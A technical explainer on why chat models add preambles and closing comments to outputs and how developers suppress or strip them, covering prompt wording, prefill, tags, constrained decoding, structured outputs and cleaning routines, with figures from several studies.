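Artifacts first became widely visible in text that people had copied by hand. In early 2024, readers noticed that an article on lithium batteries in the journal *Surfaces and Interfaces* began its introduction with "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic:". A medical case in *Radiology Case Reports* contained an apology that included "I am an AI language model". Neither the authors nor the journal had removed the phrase before publication in either case, which shows that people overlook artifacts even in short texts that several of them are supposed to read. These cases can't be used to estimate how often models produce artifacts, because a search for such phrases finds only the ones that nobody deleted.

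When stored text becomes training data, its artifacts can influence another model. Suppose 2% of the documents in a collection begin with a seven-token preamble and each document is about 670 tokens long. Preambles make up only about 0.02% of all tokens but appear in 2% of opening lines, so a model trained on the collection learns that documents sometimes begin this way. This is one reason developers who use rephrased web pages as training text strip the opening labels first.

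The effect is more direct if the texts serve as training examples for a specific task. A library might correct some pages with a large chat model and use the results to train a small, cheap one. The small model will learn to add preambles about as often as they appear in its examples. At temperature 0, it would add them only on the kinds of page where the large model did so more than half the time.

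Preambles can also make detectors, which are programs that estimate whether a person or a model wrote a text, less reliable. If 400 of the 1,000 model passages in a training set begin with "Here is" and none of the 1,000 human passages do, a detector that checks only for those two words would classify 70% of the set correctly without learning anything about style. Once someone deletes the preambles, its accuracy would fall to 50%, no better than chance. It would also misclassify human writing that begins with the same words, such as "Here is what my grandmother taught me".

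The same problem can distort research on how models write. Scientific abstracts seldom use "you" to address the reader, so a few closing offers of help could make model-written abstracts look unusually personal. The short exclamations and colons in preambles would also affect comparisons of sentence length or punctuation. Nakajima and Mizuno trimmed such passages from their rewritten abstracts, and they were also removed from the model-written samples in the AI Brown corpus.

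An artifact can become harder to remove when a second model processes the text. Suppose one model corrects a letter and adds "I fixed two spelling mistakes." If a second model is then asked to translate the result into French, it may translate that sentence too and put it at the end of the letter.

The closest evidence comes from a study of a related mistake, *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026), where "artifact" means the pasted text. The researchers gave 20 models 300 simulated requests in which a user asks for an edit, pastes in a text and then types a casual remark below it, such as "I barely slept last night". The remark asks for nothing and doesn't belong in the text. They checked whether its wording or meaning appeared in the edited text. To avoid false alarms, they compared each result with the same model's edit of the same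 text without the remark.

When the remark was on the line directly below the pasted text, all 20 models made the mistake, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. The rate was 19.0% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 32.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding a blank line before the remark did not significantly reduce the rate for any model. When the remark suited the text, as a code comment suits a program, the rates for the same three models rose to between 56.0% and 65.3%.

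This is only indirect evidence about preambles. The remarks imitated a user's and came after the text, whereas a preamble comes before it and usually announces that something follows, which may make it easier to recognise. Closing comments are a better match because they also come directly below the text and often make no request. If 2% of a first model's replies had closing comments and a second model included them in its output at the rates measured for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, between 380 and 640 of every 100,000 final texts would contain one.

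Markers around the pasted text significantly reduced the mistake rate in 19 of the 20 models. The rate fell to 2.0% for Claude Opus 4.8, 3.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 11.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and adding an instruction to leave out anything outside the markers brought all three to zero. A pipeline may not get the same benefit, because Panthi and colleagues knew exactly where the pasted text ended and could place the markers correctly. A program that puts markers around the first model's entire reply also encloses the preamble and closing comment, so the second model receives both as part of the text.

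After this second step, a filter may no longer recognise the artifact. In one edit, DeepSeek V4 Pro turned the remark about sleep into "After a sleepless night, I can't decide whether this approach is justified", which reads like something the question's writer might have said. Translation can also hide a preamble, because a filter that looks for "Here is the corrected text:" will not find "Voici le texte corrigé :".

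## Can the prompt prevent it or mark where the wanted text begins and ends?

Rewording the prompt can make preambles and closing comments rarer but can't rule them out, because an instruction only changes the probability of each possible token. The prompt can also ask the model to mark where the wanted text begins and ends, so that a program can find it even when the reply contains other text.

### Four ways to ask for a bare result

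The simplest request asks for the result and nothing more:

```
Correct the spelling in this sentence. Return only the corrected sentence.
The ship lef Cadiz at dawn.
```

*From Prompts to Templates* (2025) tested this kind of instruction on 15 prompts that asked for JSON and described each field. Without it, Llama 3 70B returned only JSON in 40% of cases and GPT-4o in 86.67%. Both models reached 100% when the prompts included "Do not provide any other output text beyond the JSON string".

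The large gain comes from a small sample. If each model answered each prompt once, 15 clean replies out of 15 are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 18%, at 95% confidence. The researchers also counted JSON inside a code fence as clean, although a standard JSON parser would reject it. Such fences appeared in 16.67% of cases.

The added sentence was a prohibition. Anthropic, which develops Claude, generally advises in its guide *Prompting best practices* to describe the wanted output instead of listing what to avoid. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*. They gave models 100 short tasks, each requiring an exact number of words, and changed only how that requirement was phrased. Headings and framing text counted towards the total, so a preamble would usually have made the count wrong.

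In tests by Zhan and colleagues across 11 models, "Answer using exactly N words" produced the right length in 49.5% of replies, compared with 39.0% for "Do not use more or fewer than N words" and 28.9% for "Avoid using any number of words other than N." But a different sentence with "avoid" did almost as well as the positive version, and in a separate test on nine models, a positive sentence that put the number at the end lost 18.2 points, so negation can't be the whole explanation. Wording also mattered in their test that required JSON with no extra prose, but the effect went in a different direction.

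It therefore makes sense to try a few wordings on the pipeline's own texts and to repeat the test after changing models, because the effect of a wording also varies by model. When Zhan and colleagues switched from the positive wording to the most disruptive alternative, 24.1% of the pairwise rankings between models reversed.

A developer can also explain that a program will read the reply:

```
A program will copy your whole reply into a book, so any extra words
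would appear in print. Return only the corrected sentence.
```

This supplies the information that the chat template leaves out. Anthropic recommends giving reasons for instructions. In its example, the prompt explains that a text-to-speech program will read the reply aloud and can't pronounce ellipses. Anthropic gives no figures to support this advice. A reason probably helps by covering cases the developer did not list. A ban on "Here is" applies to one kind of opening, but the sentence about the book also gives the model grounds to leave out a closing comment or a code fence.

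Worked examples show the model what a finished reply looks like:

```
Original: The capten was il.
Corrected: The captain was ill.

Original: CHAPTER TWO
Corrected: CHAPTER TWO

Original: The ship lef Cadiz at dawn.
```

The heading is there because it needs no correction. Without such an example, the model might answer that the text contains no mistakes.

*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that a single trivial example removed almost all formatting failures in most of the six models tested, which had to put their answers in a box. Qwen3-8B had repeated parts of the prompt's template in 43.8% of replies, but almost never did so once given the example. The exception was Qwen3-32B, which still ran out of its 50-token limit and left out the box in 38.6% of answers, down from 98.2%.

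Finally, the prompt can end with a label, such as "Corrected:" on a new line after the last sentence above. A base model would continue directly from the label. A chat model's template puts the assistant-turn marker between the label and the reply, so the model can still begin with "Here" or repeat the label. Examples of what follows the label should make both less likely.

There seems to be no controlled comparison of all four methods on one editing task. They are ranked here from weakest to strongest by how closely each one specifies the start of the reply, but the order may differ for a particular model.

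### What a ban on preambles can cost

Telling a model to skip the preamble can make the rest of its reply worse in open-ended writing. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave two small models 40 requests for explanations, advice and comparisons, with and without such an instruction. GPT-4o compared the two replies to each request and rated how thoroughly they covered the topic. The instruction lowered the ratings by 17.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and by 40.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B, whose average reply shrank from 448 words to 113.

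Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues think that the friendly opener triggers a full answer, so the model gives a minimal answer when the opener is banned. The instruction may also be responsible, since a model could interpret "no preamble" as a request to be brief. Their tests with bans on commas and on the word "the" fit this second explanation quite well. They could predict much of the variation in reply length from the model's internal state before it had written any tokens. A test that skipped the opener without mentioning it in the prompt would help separate the two explanations.

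For those other bans, the researchers found a partial remedy in letting the models write freely and then rewrite their own text to obey the ban. The rewritten text kept 59% to 96% of the original length, compared with 13% to 52% when the models had to obey from the start. The rewrite requires a second call, and its reply can have its own preamble. For explanations and other open-ended writing, it may be easier to let the model write its preamble and have a program remove it.

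A strict request for the answer alone can also prevent useful reasoning. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six prompt settings on six models, five of which allowed the separate reasoning mode to be switched off completely. In those five, a strict instruction raised the average share of answer-only replies to open-ended questions from near zero to roughly 40%, and accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points.

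Much of the unwanted text in that experiment was reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its reasoning mode off, still wrote out its steps in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended questions. Bare answers were more common on yes-or-no questions, and they were easier to get when Lei and colleagues rewrote a question to include the possible answers. Bare answers are probably also easier to get in spelling correction, because the source already contains most of the answer. The developer can also compare the reply's length with the source's to detect a reply that has shrunk.

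### Prefill

A prefill is the beginning of the model's answer, written by the developer. The software places it after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. If the prefill has k tokens, the model chooses only the rest of the reply, with probability

P(yₖ₊₁, …, yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₖ)

The factor for the first token, P(y₁ | x), no longer appears because the developer has already written that token. It therefore doesn't matter that the model would have begun with "Here" 60% of the time.

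An older Anthropic documentation page compares Claude's responses with and without a prefill when asked to turn a product description into JSON. Without a prefill, Claude wrote a preamble, put the JSON inside a code fence, then listed the same details again and offered more help. With an opening brace as the prefill, it returned only the JSON that follows the brace, so the program has to add the brace back before parsing.

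JSON is easy to prefill because it always starts with a known character. The start of a corrected sentence isn't known in advance, and prefilling the first word of the source could preserve a spelling mistake. Developers got around this by writing the preamble themselves. If the prefill is "Here is the requested summary:" followed by a line break, the natural continuation is the summary. Because the preamble is part of the request, the returned text starts after it.

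*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* also tested prefill on its own, and it prevented formatting failures about as well as the single example did. Better formatting did not always mean better answers. For Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, the example significantly improved the results, while the prefill made them slightly but not significantly worse. In *Uncovering Differences in Persuasive Language in Russian versus English Wikipedia* (2024), the parser could read fewer than 10% of a Llama model's first replies. The figure rose to about 90% when the researchers gave three examples instead of one and prefilled the label "Q1:". They made both changes together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

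Prefill doesn't directly prevent closing comments, because the model can still add text after the wanted output. In Anthropic's JSON example, the closing comment disappeared along with the preamble, perhaps because a chatty opening makes a chatty ending more likely, but one example isn't enough to establish that.

Claude models from 4.6 on no longer support prefill. A request that ends with a partly written assistant turn returns a 400 error (invalid request), so a pipeline that depends on prefill will fail when someone moves it to one of these models. Older models still accept prefill, and developers who run open-weight models themselves can use it because they control the template.

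Anthropic says its models now follow instructions well enough that most uses of prefill are unnecessary. To avoid preambles, it suggests putting "Respond directly without preamble" in the system prompt, along with a ban on phrases such as "Here is...". It also suggests tags around the output, tool calls, or structured outputs, which restrict the reply to a given format. If a preamble still occasionally appears, the program should strip it.

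This last piece of advice matters because the other instructions offer no guarantee. Prefill fixed the first token, whereas a system prompt only makes the unwanted tokens less likely. The suggested wording also covers only openings, so a developer who wants to prevent closing comments has to add something like "Stop after the corrected sentence."

### A fixed opening line

A program can easily delete a preamble if it knows the exact words. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Nemotron-CC* when they rephrased web pages at NVIDIA to make training data. One of their prompts asked for a paraphrase in the style of Wikipedia and told the model to begin on a separate line with "Here is a paraphrased version:". A cleaning program then removed that line. The Wikipedia-style rewrites came to about 709 billion tokens, far too many to check by hand.

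The requested line is close to what a chat model might write anyway, so the instruction only has to make the wording uniform. The prompt for questions and answers also dictated an opening line. But the cleaning program also removed "Paraphrased Text:" and quotation marks around whole replies, which suggests that the model did not always begin as instructed.

For a correction task, the prompt could say:

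```
Begin your reply with the line "Corrected text:" and put the
corrected text on the next line.
```

The program should delete the first line only if it exactly matches the requested line, and only once, in case the source has a heading with the same words. If the first line is different, the program should set the reply aside or repeat the request. A missing line shows that the model didn't follow the requested format, though the reply may still be usable.

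The fixed line marks only the start of the wanted text. If the model adds "I fixed one spelling mistake." at the end, the program will save that sentence too. In another prompt, Su and colleagues forbade titles, notes and comments to prevent additions, but the model may not follow a plain instruction like this.

### Tags around the wanted text

A pair of tags marks both ends:

```
Correct the spelling of the text between the <source> tags. Put the
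corrected text, and nothing else, between <result> and </result>.
<source>The ship lef Cadiz at dawn.</source>
```

Suppose the model replies:

```
Here is the corrected sentence:
<result>The ship left Cadiz at dawn.</result>
I fixed one spelling mistake.
```

The program keeps only the text between the opening tag and the closing tag that follows it, so the preamble and closing comment remain in the reply but don't reach the book. If the model refuses without writing the tags, the program finds no result and can report a failure instead of storing the apology.

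*Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* describes a switch to this method partway through a project. With the new prompts, the program took the content of the first pair of `<text>` tags instead of having to pick out one paraphrase and delete labels. The researchers call this much simpler and more efficient. They do not compare error rates, so the clearest gain is that the filter takes less work to write and maintain.

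Their prompts also used a prefill. They ended with the opening tag, placed after the marker that closes the user's message, so the model began writing inside the tags. The returned text then normally contains only the closing tag, and the program has to add the opening one before it looks for a pair. These prompts can't be used unchanged with current Claude models, but asking the model to write both tags avoids the problem.

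Developers often combine tags with a ban on other text. *Sustainable LLM Inference for Edge AI* (2025) told models to print only the answer between `<ANS>` tags and never to explain it. A prompt in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) asked for a number between `<ans>` tags, forbade any surrounding text, and repeated the restriction after the question. This is sensible because the tags still show where the answer is if the model ignores the ban. If a question requires reasoning, the prompt can allow it before the opening tag.

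### When the tags fail

Sometimes the closing tag is missing:

```
<result>The ship left Cadiz at dawn.
I fixed one spelling mistake.
```

If the closing tag is missing, the model may have omitted it, or the reply may have reached its length limit. A program that keeps everything after the opening tag would save any closing comment in the first case and an incomplete text in the second. Rejecting the reply and repeating the request is safer, with a higher limit if the interface reports that the reply was too long. *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* used a rougher test for cut-off replies and discarded any passage that ended in a letter. That test would miss a reply cut off just after a full stop and would discard a complete heading.

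A reply can also contain two pairs of tags, often because the model offers an alternative:

```
<result>The ship left Cadiz at dawn.</result>
Or, more formally:
<result>The vessel departed from Cadiz at dawn.</result>
```

Taking the text from the first pair of tags is risky when only one answer can be right, because the model might write a draft there and improve it in the second pair. The first pair might even be empty, if the model writes that it will put the text between `<result></result>`. For such tasks, the program should accept a reply only if it contains exactly one opening tag followed by exactly one closing tag. This check also protects against the common programming mistake of using a search pattern that runs from the first opening tag to the last closing tag, which would keep the text in both pairs and the words between them.

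The source may already contain the chosen tags. This is a risk with `<text>`, which is also an element of SVG, a format for drawings on web pages. If a manual explains SVG, its corrected text may include `</text>` in the middle of a sentence, and a program that stops at the first closing tag will lose everything after it. To prevent this, the program can search the source before sending it and choose a tag name that doesn't occur there, such as `<result_4821>`. It can generate a new number for each request.

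The source and the result should have different tag names too. Some software for running open-weight models returns the prompt together with the reply. If both texts use `<text>`, the first tagged passage is the uncorrected source, and a program that keeps the first one will store it as the correction. This error is easy to miss because the stored text looks normal apart from the spelling mistakes the model was supposed to fix.

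The hardest failure to catch is a preamble inside the tags:

```
<result>Here is the corrected sentence: The ship left Cadiz at dawn.</result>
```

If the model puts a preamble or comment inside the tags, every check on the tags still succeeds, because there is exactly one pair in the right order. An example in the prompt can make this mistake less likely by showing the corrected text directly after the opening tag. The program can detect the mistake only from the words between the tags or by comparing them with the source. It should run such a check on the extracted text before saving it, even when the tags are correct.

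## Can the interface restrict the output to the wanted content?

An instruction in the prompt can only make a preamble less likely, but some interfaces can prevent one through constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break a given format. They can, for example, give the word "Here" a probability of zero at the start of a reply. This can keep comments from appearing around the result, though the model can still write one inside a free-text field.

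### How constrained decoding works

The developer first describes the format. For a spelling correction, this JSON schema permits one object with one field, which must contain text:

```
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {"corrected": {"type": "string"}},
 "required": ["corrected"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
```

Software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determines what may come next at each point in the output. Before the model's next token is picked, the software works out which tokens the grammar allows. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give a formula that amounts to

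P′(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) = P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / Zₜ if the grammar allows yₜ, and 0 otherwise

where Zₜ is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens at that step.

Suppose the model assigns these probabilities to the first token of its reply. Many vocabularies have a single token for a brace followed by a quotation mark, as well as one for the brace alone, so two tokens fit the schema.

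| First token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| `Here` | 0.60 | 0 |
| `The` | 0.30 | 0 |
| `{` | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| `{"` | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| All others | 0.07 | 0 |

The grammar forces the reply to start with an opening brace, even though the model assigned that a probability of only 3% (Z = 0.03). It then forces the field's name, the colon and the opening quotation mark. Inside the quotation marks it allows almost any text. After the closing quotation mark it allows only the closing brace, and then the model can only end its turn. Unlike a prefill, the grammar therefore also prevents a closing comment or a code fence after the object.

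### Artifacts inside a text field

The schema above accepts this output:

```
{"corrected": "Here is the corrected sentence:\n\nThe ship left Cadiz at dawn.\n\nI fixed one spelling mistake."}
```

A JSON string field can hold a whole chat reply, including any preamble and comments, because JSON writes line breaks as `\n`. The output still parses and the field has the right type, so the unwanted text causes no error. A field description such as "the corrected sentence only, without comments" may help, but it is still only an instruction to the model.

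There seems to be no published count of preambles inside such fields. The nearest measurement comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who asked models to join the last letters of four names. The models reasoned in ordinary text and then gave the answer in a JSON field. The researchers compared no enforcement, an enforced JSON format that allowed any text in the field, and a field restricted to exactly four letters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

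| Model | No enforcement | JSON enforced, any text | JSON enforced, four letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72.0 | 72.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 87.6 | 87.6 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.7 |

Enforcing the format alone changed very little. The gains came from restricting what the field could contain, which repaired answers such as "H E N E" and answers with a missing or doubled letter. Only the stray spaces resemble artifacts, so these figures don't measure how often preambles occur. They do show that a substantial share of replies can be valid objects containing a faulty string.

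A comment can also replace the answer entirely, which leaves the result missing, as a refusal would. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano solve competition mathematics problems and put the result between XML tags. Accuracy was 2.7 points lower than in free text when the prompt only asked for XML, and 59.4 points lower when software enforced the format. With enforcement, some answer fields contained remarks such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The same model did well with enforced JSON. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained it for JSON and that the training didn't carry over to other formats.

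Programs therefore still need to check the contents. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models with the schema only in the prompt. The most common failure was JSON inside a code fence. Removing the fence fixed only 48.0% of the 681 fenced failures, and most of the rest had a field that was too long. Verma did not test constrained decoding, which would have prevented the fence but not necessarily the excess length. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the interface for Claude does not enforce string length limits. Most of Anthropic's software libraries move such a limit into the field's description, and some then check the reply against it.

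A schema can also require a text to match a pattern, so a developer could try to ban openings such as "Here is". Anthropic's interface supports simple patterns but not lookahead, the usual way to express "does not begin with". Where a developer can write such a ban, it would also block a story that begins "Here is what my grandmother taught me", and the model would have to open its reply with other words.

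### A closed list of labels

Labelling tasks don't need free text. If a program sorts messages into "spam" and "not spam", the schema can allow only those two values, which rules out comments. In a test by Nguyen and colleagues, four small models classified film reviews as positive or negative. Restricting them to the two labels left accuracy unchanged in three models and raised it by 0.2 points in the fourth. These models already gave usable labels, so the restriction made little difference. It helps more when a model often adds explanations.

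The wording of the labels can affect accuracy. When the researchers banned "Positive" and "Negative" and made the models choose among words such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing", accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points. The test was deliberately awkward because the prompt still asked for the banned labels, but it is sensible to list the labels that the prompt uses.

A restriction can also turn a useful comment into a wrong label. Suppose a model's unrestricted reply to a message would be "spam" with probability 0.30, "not spam" with probability 0.10, "not enough information to tell" with probability 0.50, and something else with probability 0.10. The first token is then "not" with probability 0.60 and "spam" with probability 0.30. If only the two labels are allowed, rescaling raises these probabilities to 67% and 33%, and "not" can only be followed by "spam". The program therefore receives "not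 spam" two times out of three, although "spam" was three times as likely as "not spam" without the restriction.

This happens because the software checks only whether the next token is legal, not how likely the model is to complete a legal reply after it. Lee and colleagues call the method myopic. Grammar-aligned decoding is meant to correct the distortion by preserving the relative probabilities of complete replies, which would give "spam" a 75% probability in this example. Doing this exactly takes too much computation, so practical versions approximate it. A simpler precaution is to add a third label, "unclear", and explain in the prompt when to use it.

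Programs that use Claude should also ignore capitalization when they compare labels. Anthropic warns that the model may return "Conversation Topic 3" without any error when the schema lists "Conversation topic 3".

### Does a restricted format make answers worse?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu et al., 2024) started a long dispute by reporting that format restrictions weaken reasoning. The study gave five models arithmetic and logic problems and compared free text, a prompt that requested a format, and JSON mode (an older setting that guarantees valid JSON but not a particular schema). Stricter formats generally lowered reasoning scores, but JSON mode matched or beat free text on some classification tasks.

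Part of the loss occurred because every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo on the last-letter task put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model had to answer before working through the problem. In a later test with GPT-4o mini, JSON mode scored 6 to 8 points below free text on three reasoning tasks. An enforced schema scored 2.9 and 1.1 points below free text on two of them and 3.0 points above it on the third.

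In *Say What You Mean*, Will Kurt of .txt, a company that develops constrained-decoding software, replied that the comparison was unfair. He pointed out that one of the JSON-mode prompts included the instruction to "use the tool" but no description of a tool and no reference to JSON. When Kurt reran three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, the structured replies scored one, four and three percentage points higher.

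Kurt's criticism of the prompts is convincing, but the reruns are weaker evidence that structure improves answers. The last-letter test has 150 questions, so a four-point lead is about six answers. Kurt's schema for that task also allowed only four capital letters in the answer field. Some of the gain may therefore have come from excluding impossible answers, as in the later experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, rather than from the JSON format.

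To separate the effect of the prompt from that of the decoder, Lee and colleagues compared free text, a prompt requesting a format, and the same prompt with the format enforced by the decoder. In six open-weight models, requesting the format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. The loss or gain was statistically significant in 39 combinations of model, task and format. In 36 of these, the effect appeared with the prompt alone.

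Newer closed models mostly avoided the loss. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 1.6 points higher with enforced JSON than with free text, and Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 4.3 points higher. Lee and colleagues couldn't determine whether special training or something else made these models more robust.

Nguyen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about enforcement. Their proof uses the rescaling formula, which divides the original probability of an answer that fits the grammar by the product of the Z values from every step. None of these values exceeds 1, so if the correct answer fits the grammar, its probability can't fall. The proof assumes that the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same. It also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as a failure, which makes enforcement look better than it would with a tolerant parser.

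That choice explains some of their most dramatic results. Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on school arithmetic in JSON without enforcement and 86.7% with it. Only 0.2% of its unenforced replies passed the strict parser, which rejected JSON in a code fence. Removing the fences might have recovered many of the rejected answers without constrained decoding.

Other tests from 2026 found real losses:

- *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) asked models for records such as orders and invoices. Enforcement raised one weak model from 0% to 75%, but the much larger Hermes 4 405B fell from 92.5% to 35.0% on its first attempts.
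- *ExtractBench* (2026) repeated 210 extractions from documents with the structured modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each accepted only part of JSON Schema, and accuracy could fall even when the output was valid. For company filings with a 369-field schema, none of the outputs was valid.
- *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that a model with fewer than three billion parameters may spend much of its capacity on the format and return a wrong answer in a valid schema.

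These results don't contradict the proof, because a vendor's structured mode can change more than the allowed tokens. For example, when a developer turns on structured outputs for Claude, Anthropic also adds a system prompt that explains the format, so the developer gets the effects of both changes. In *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025), Anthropic promised the feature "without any impact to model performance" but gave no figures.

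None of these studies tested spelling correction with a single-field schema. A developer can measure any loss of accuracy by running a few hundred paragraphs with and without the schema and comparing the character error rates.

### Letting the model reason first

When a task needs reasoning, the model should do it before the restricted part begins. The easiest way is to put an explanation field before the answer field. With Claude, however, Anthropic places all required fields before all optional ones, so if "answer" is required and "reason" is optional, the answer comes first. Tam and colleagues found the same mistake in JSON mode. Anthropic also warns that the model may refuse to fill in a field that asks for its step-by-step reasoning, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

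Another option is to make two calls, the first to get an answer in free text and the second to convert it to the required format. Lee and colleagues compared this with a single formatted reply in 72 combinations of model, task and format. With two calls, accuracy rose significantly in 42 and fell in two, with an average gain of 6.8 points. This method uses roughly twice as many tokens, and the second call can introduce errors.

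Models with a separate thinking mode can reason before their visible reply. In the same study, thinking raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points, with significant gains in 43 combinations and losses in 11. It did not reliably help with writing. When models had to write in LaTeX, thinking did not close the quality gap and sometimes widened it.

Enforcement can also start partway through a reply. In *Thinking before constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) let the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, then constrain the rest. Their later study used the token that normally ends a reply as the trigger. When the model produces it, the software makes the model add a JSON object with the final answer. On school arithmetic, this matched or beat reasoning inside a JSON field for all nine models, by up to 12.4 points. The program reads only the final object, so a preamble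 in the free part does no harm.

### Structured outputs and tool calls

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer constrained decoding as "structured outputs". The developer sends a schema with the request and receives an object that fits it. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reported that GPT-4o with the feature followed complex schemas in 100% of tests, compared with under 40% for an older GPT-4 model. Because the models differ, the feature doesn't account for the whole gap.

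Despite this guarantee, the output may not match the schema if the model refuses or reaches the token limit, according to both OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* and Anthropic's guide. With Claude, either case can return a status code that normally means success, so a program should check why the model stopped before it reads the text. Anthropic's stop reasons for these cases are "refusal" and "max_tokens".

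OpenAI's *Model guidance* recommends that developers using the company's own interface remove the schema from the prompt and rely on Structured Outputs. Developers who run open-weight models themselves should still describe the format in the prompt, since Lee and colleagues found that enforcing a grammar without mentioning the format produced incoherent output.

Tool calls can also restrict the output. A tool is a function the developer describes to the model, such as `save_correction`, with the corrected text as its argument. The model writes the argument and the program runs the function. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* explains that, without strict mode, Claude might send the text "2" where the function expects a number, or leave out a required field. Strict mode uses constrained decoding to prevent both errors.

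Strict mode applies only if the model calls the tool. The model may instead reply in ordinary text, such as "The sentence is now correct: The ship left Cadiz at dawn." Developers used to prevent this by forcing a tool call, but Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 no longer support forced calls. Requests that try to force one return a 400 error. Anthropic suggests either letting the model choose, with strict mode on and a prompt that explains when to use the tool, or moving the schema to structured outputs. Structured outputs suit a correction pipeline better because every reply should contain a result, so the model doesn't need the option of replying in ordinary text.

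### A separate place for commentary

For tasks that take several steps, OpenAI advises developers to ask for a short preamble that acknowledges the request and names the first step, so that users aren't left watching an empty screen while the model works. This preamble isn't an artifact, because the developer asked for it, but it still doesn't belong in the stored result.

OpenAI's `phase` label marks an assistant message as either "commentary" or "final_answer". A chat application can show both, while a pipeline stores only the final answer. The program doesn't have to recognise the wording of a progress message, so the separation works in any language. If a program sends earlier messages back to the model, it has to keep their labels. According to *What's New* from OpenRouter, a company that provides access to many vendors' models, the label works in OpenAI's Responses API but not in the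 older Chat Completions format.

Claude returns a reply as a series of blocks, each with a type. In Claude Opus 5.5, the short notes that the model writes between tool calls arrive in "thinking" blocks instead of "text" blocks, and by default their text is empty. A pipeline that joins all the text blocks no longer includes these notes, but a chat application that displayed them now shows nothing in their place. Any reply may now start with a thinking block, so a program that always takes the first block could store an empty result. Anthropic therefore tells developers to select blocks by type, not by position.

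Separate message types make artifacts less likely because the model has somewhere else to put its remarks. A schema can do the same with a separate field for comments. In both cases, the label identifies the part to keep but doesn't guarantee that it contains only the wanted text. A message marked "final_answer" or a field named "corrected" can still begin with "Here is the corrected text:".

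## How do programs recognise and strip artifacts by their wording and layout?

A program can also remove artifacts after the model has replied. The simplest filters look for typical wording, such as "Here is", or typical layout, such as a colon followed by a blank line. They take little compute and need only the reply, but they miss wording and layouts that nobody anticipated, and they can also match wanted text.

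### A cleaning routine, step by step

Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing the Web*, had a small chat model from the French company Mistral paraphrase web pages as training text for other models. Some paraphrases began with an introduction, so they wrote a function to remove it. It works roughly like this:

```
split the output into sentences
if the first sentence contains a colon or a blank line:
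    if the part before it contains a flagged phrase:
        delete that part and return the rest
if the output contains a flagged phrase:
    discard the whole output
return the output unchanged
```

The sentence-splitting software divides text at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, not at line breaks. If a reply starts with "Here is a paraphrase", followed by a blank line and then the text, the software treats the preamble and the first real sentence as one sentence. The routine that removes preambles needs the blank line to find where the preamble ends.

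The flagged phrases include "Here's a paraphrase", "The following" and "high-quality English". The last comes from a prompt that asked for high-quality English. *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* removed the labels "Erudite paraphrase:", which came from a prompt that mentioned an erudite scholar, and "Toddler-friendly paraphrase:", which came from one that mentioned a toddler. A developer can therefore start a list of flagged phrases with the distinctive words of the prompt.

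The table shows what the routine would do with three invented outputs.

| Output | After the routine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Here's a paraphrase in high-quality English: The ship left Cadiz at dawn. | The ship left Cadiz at dawn. | Cleaned |
| I have reworded the passage for you: The ship left Cadiz at dawn. | Unchanged | Missed, because no flagged phrase comes before the colon |
| The following ships left Cadiz at dawn: the Rayo and the Neptuno. | the Rayo and the Neptuno. | Damaged, because the sentence is wanted text |

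The discard step can also lose good text. If a reply begins "Sure! Here's a paraphrase:", the routine cuts nothing, because the first sentence, "Sure!", has no colon. It then finds the flagged phrase and discards the whole reply, including the paraphrase. It would also discard a paragraph that begins "The following morning, the ship left Cadiz." This matters little for training text, because there are millions of other web pages. A library correcting a book needs every paragraph, so its program should set the reply aside for a person to check or repeat the request.

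The routine trims only the beginning of the output. A closing comment such as "I kept the original tone." stays in the text unless it contains a flagged phrase, in which case the routine discards the whole output.

Maini and colleagues inspected results by hand and put the share of remaining unwanted sentences at under 0.1%. They give no sample size, and they would have needed about 3,000 clean outputs to support that figure with 95% confidence. The figure also leaves out wanted text that the routine deleted.

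### Mistakes in the patterns

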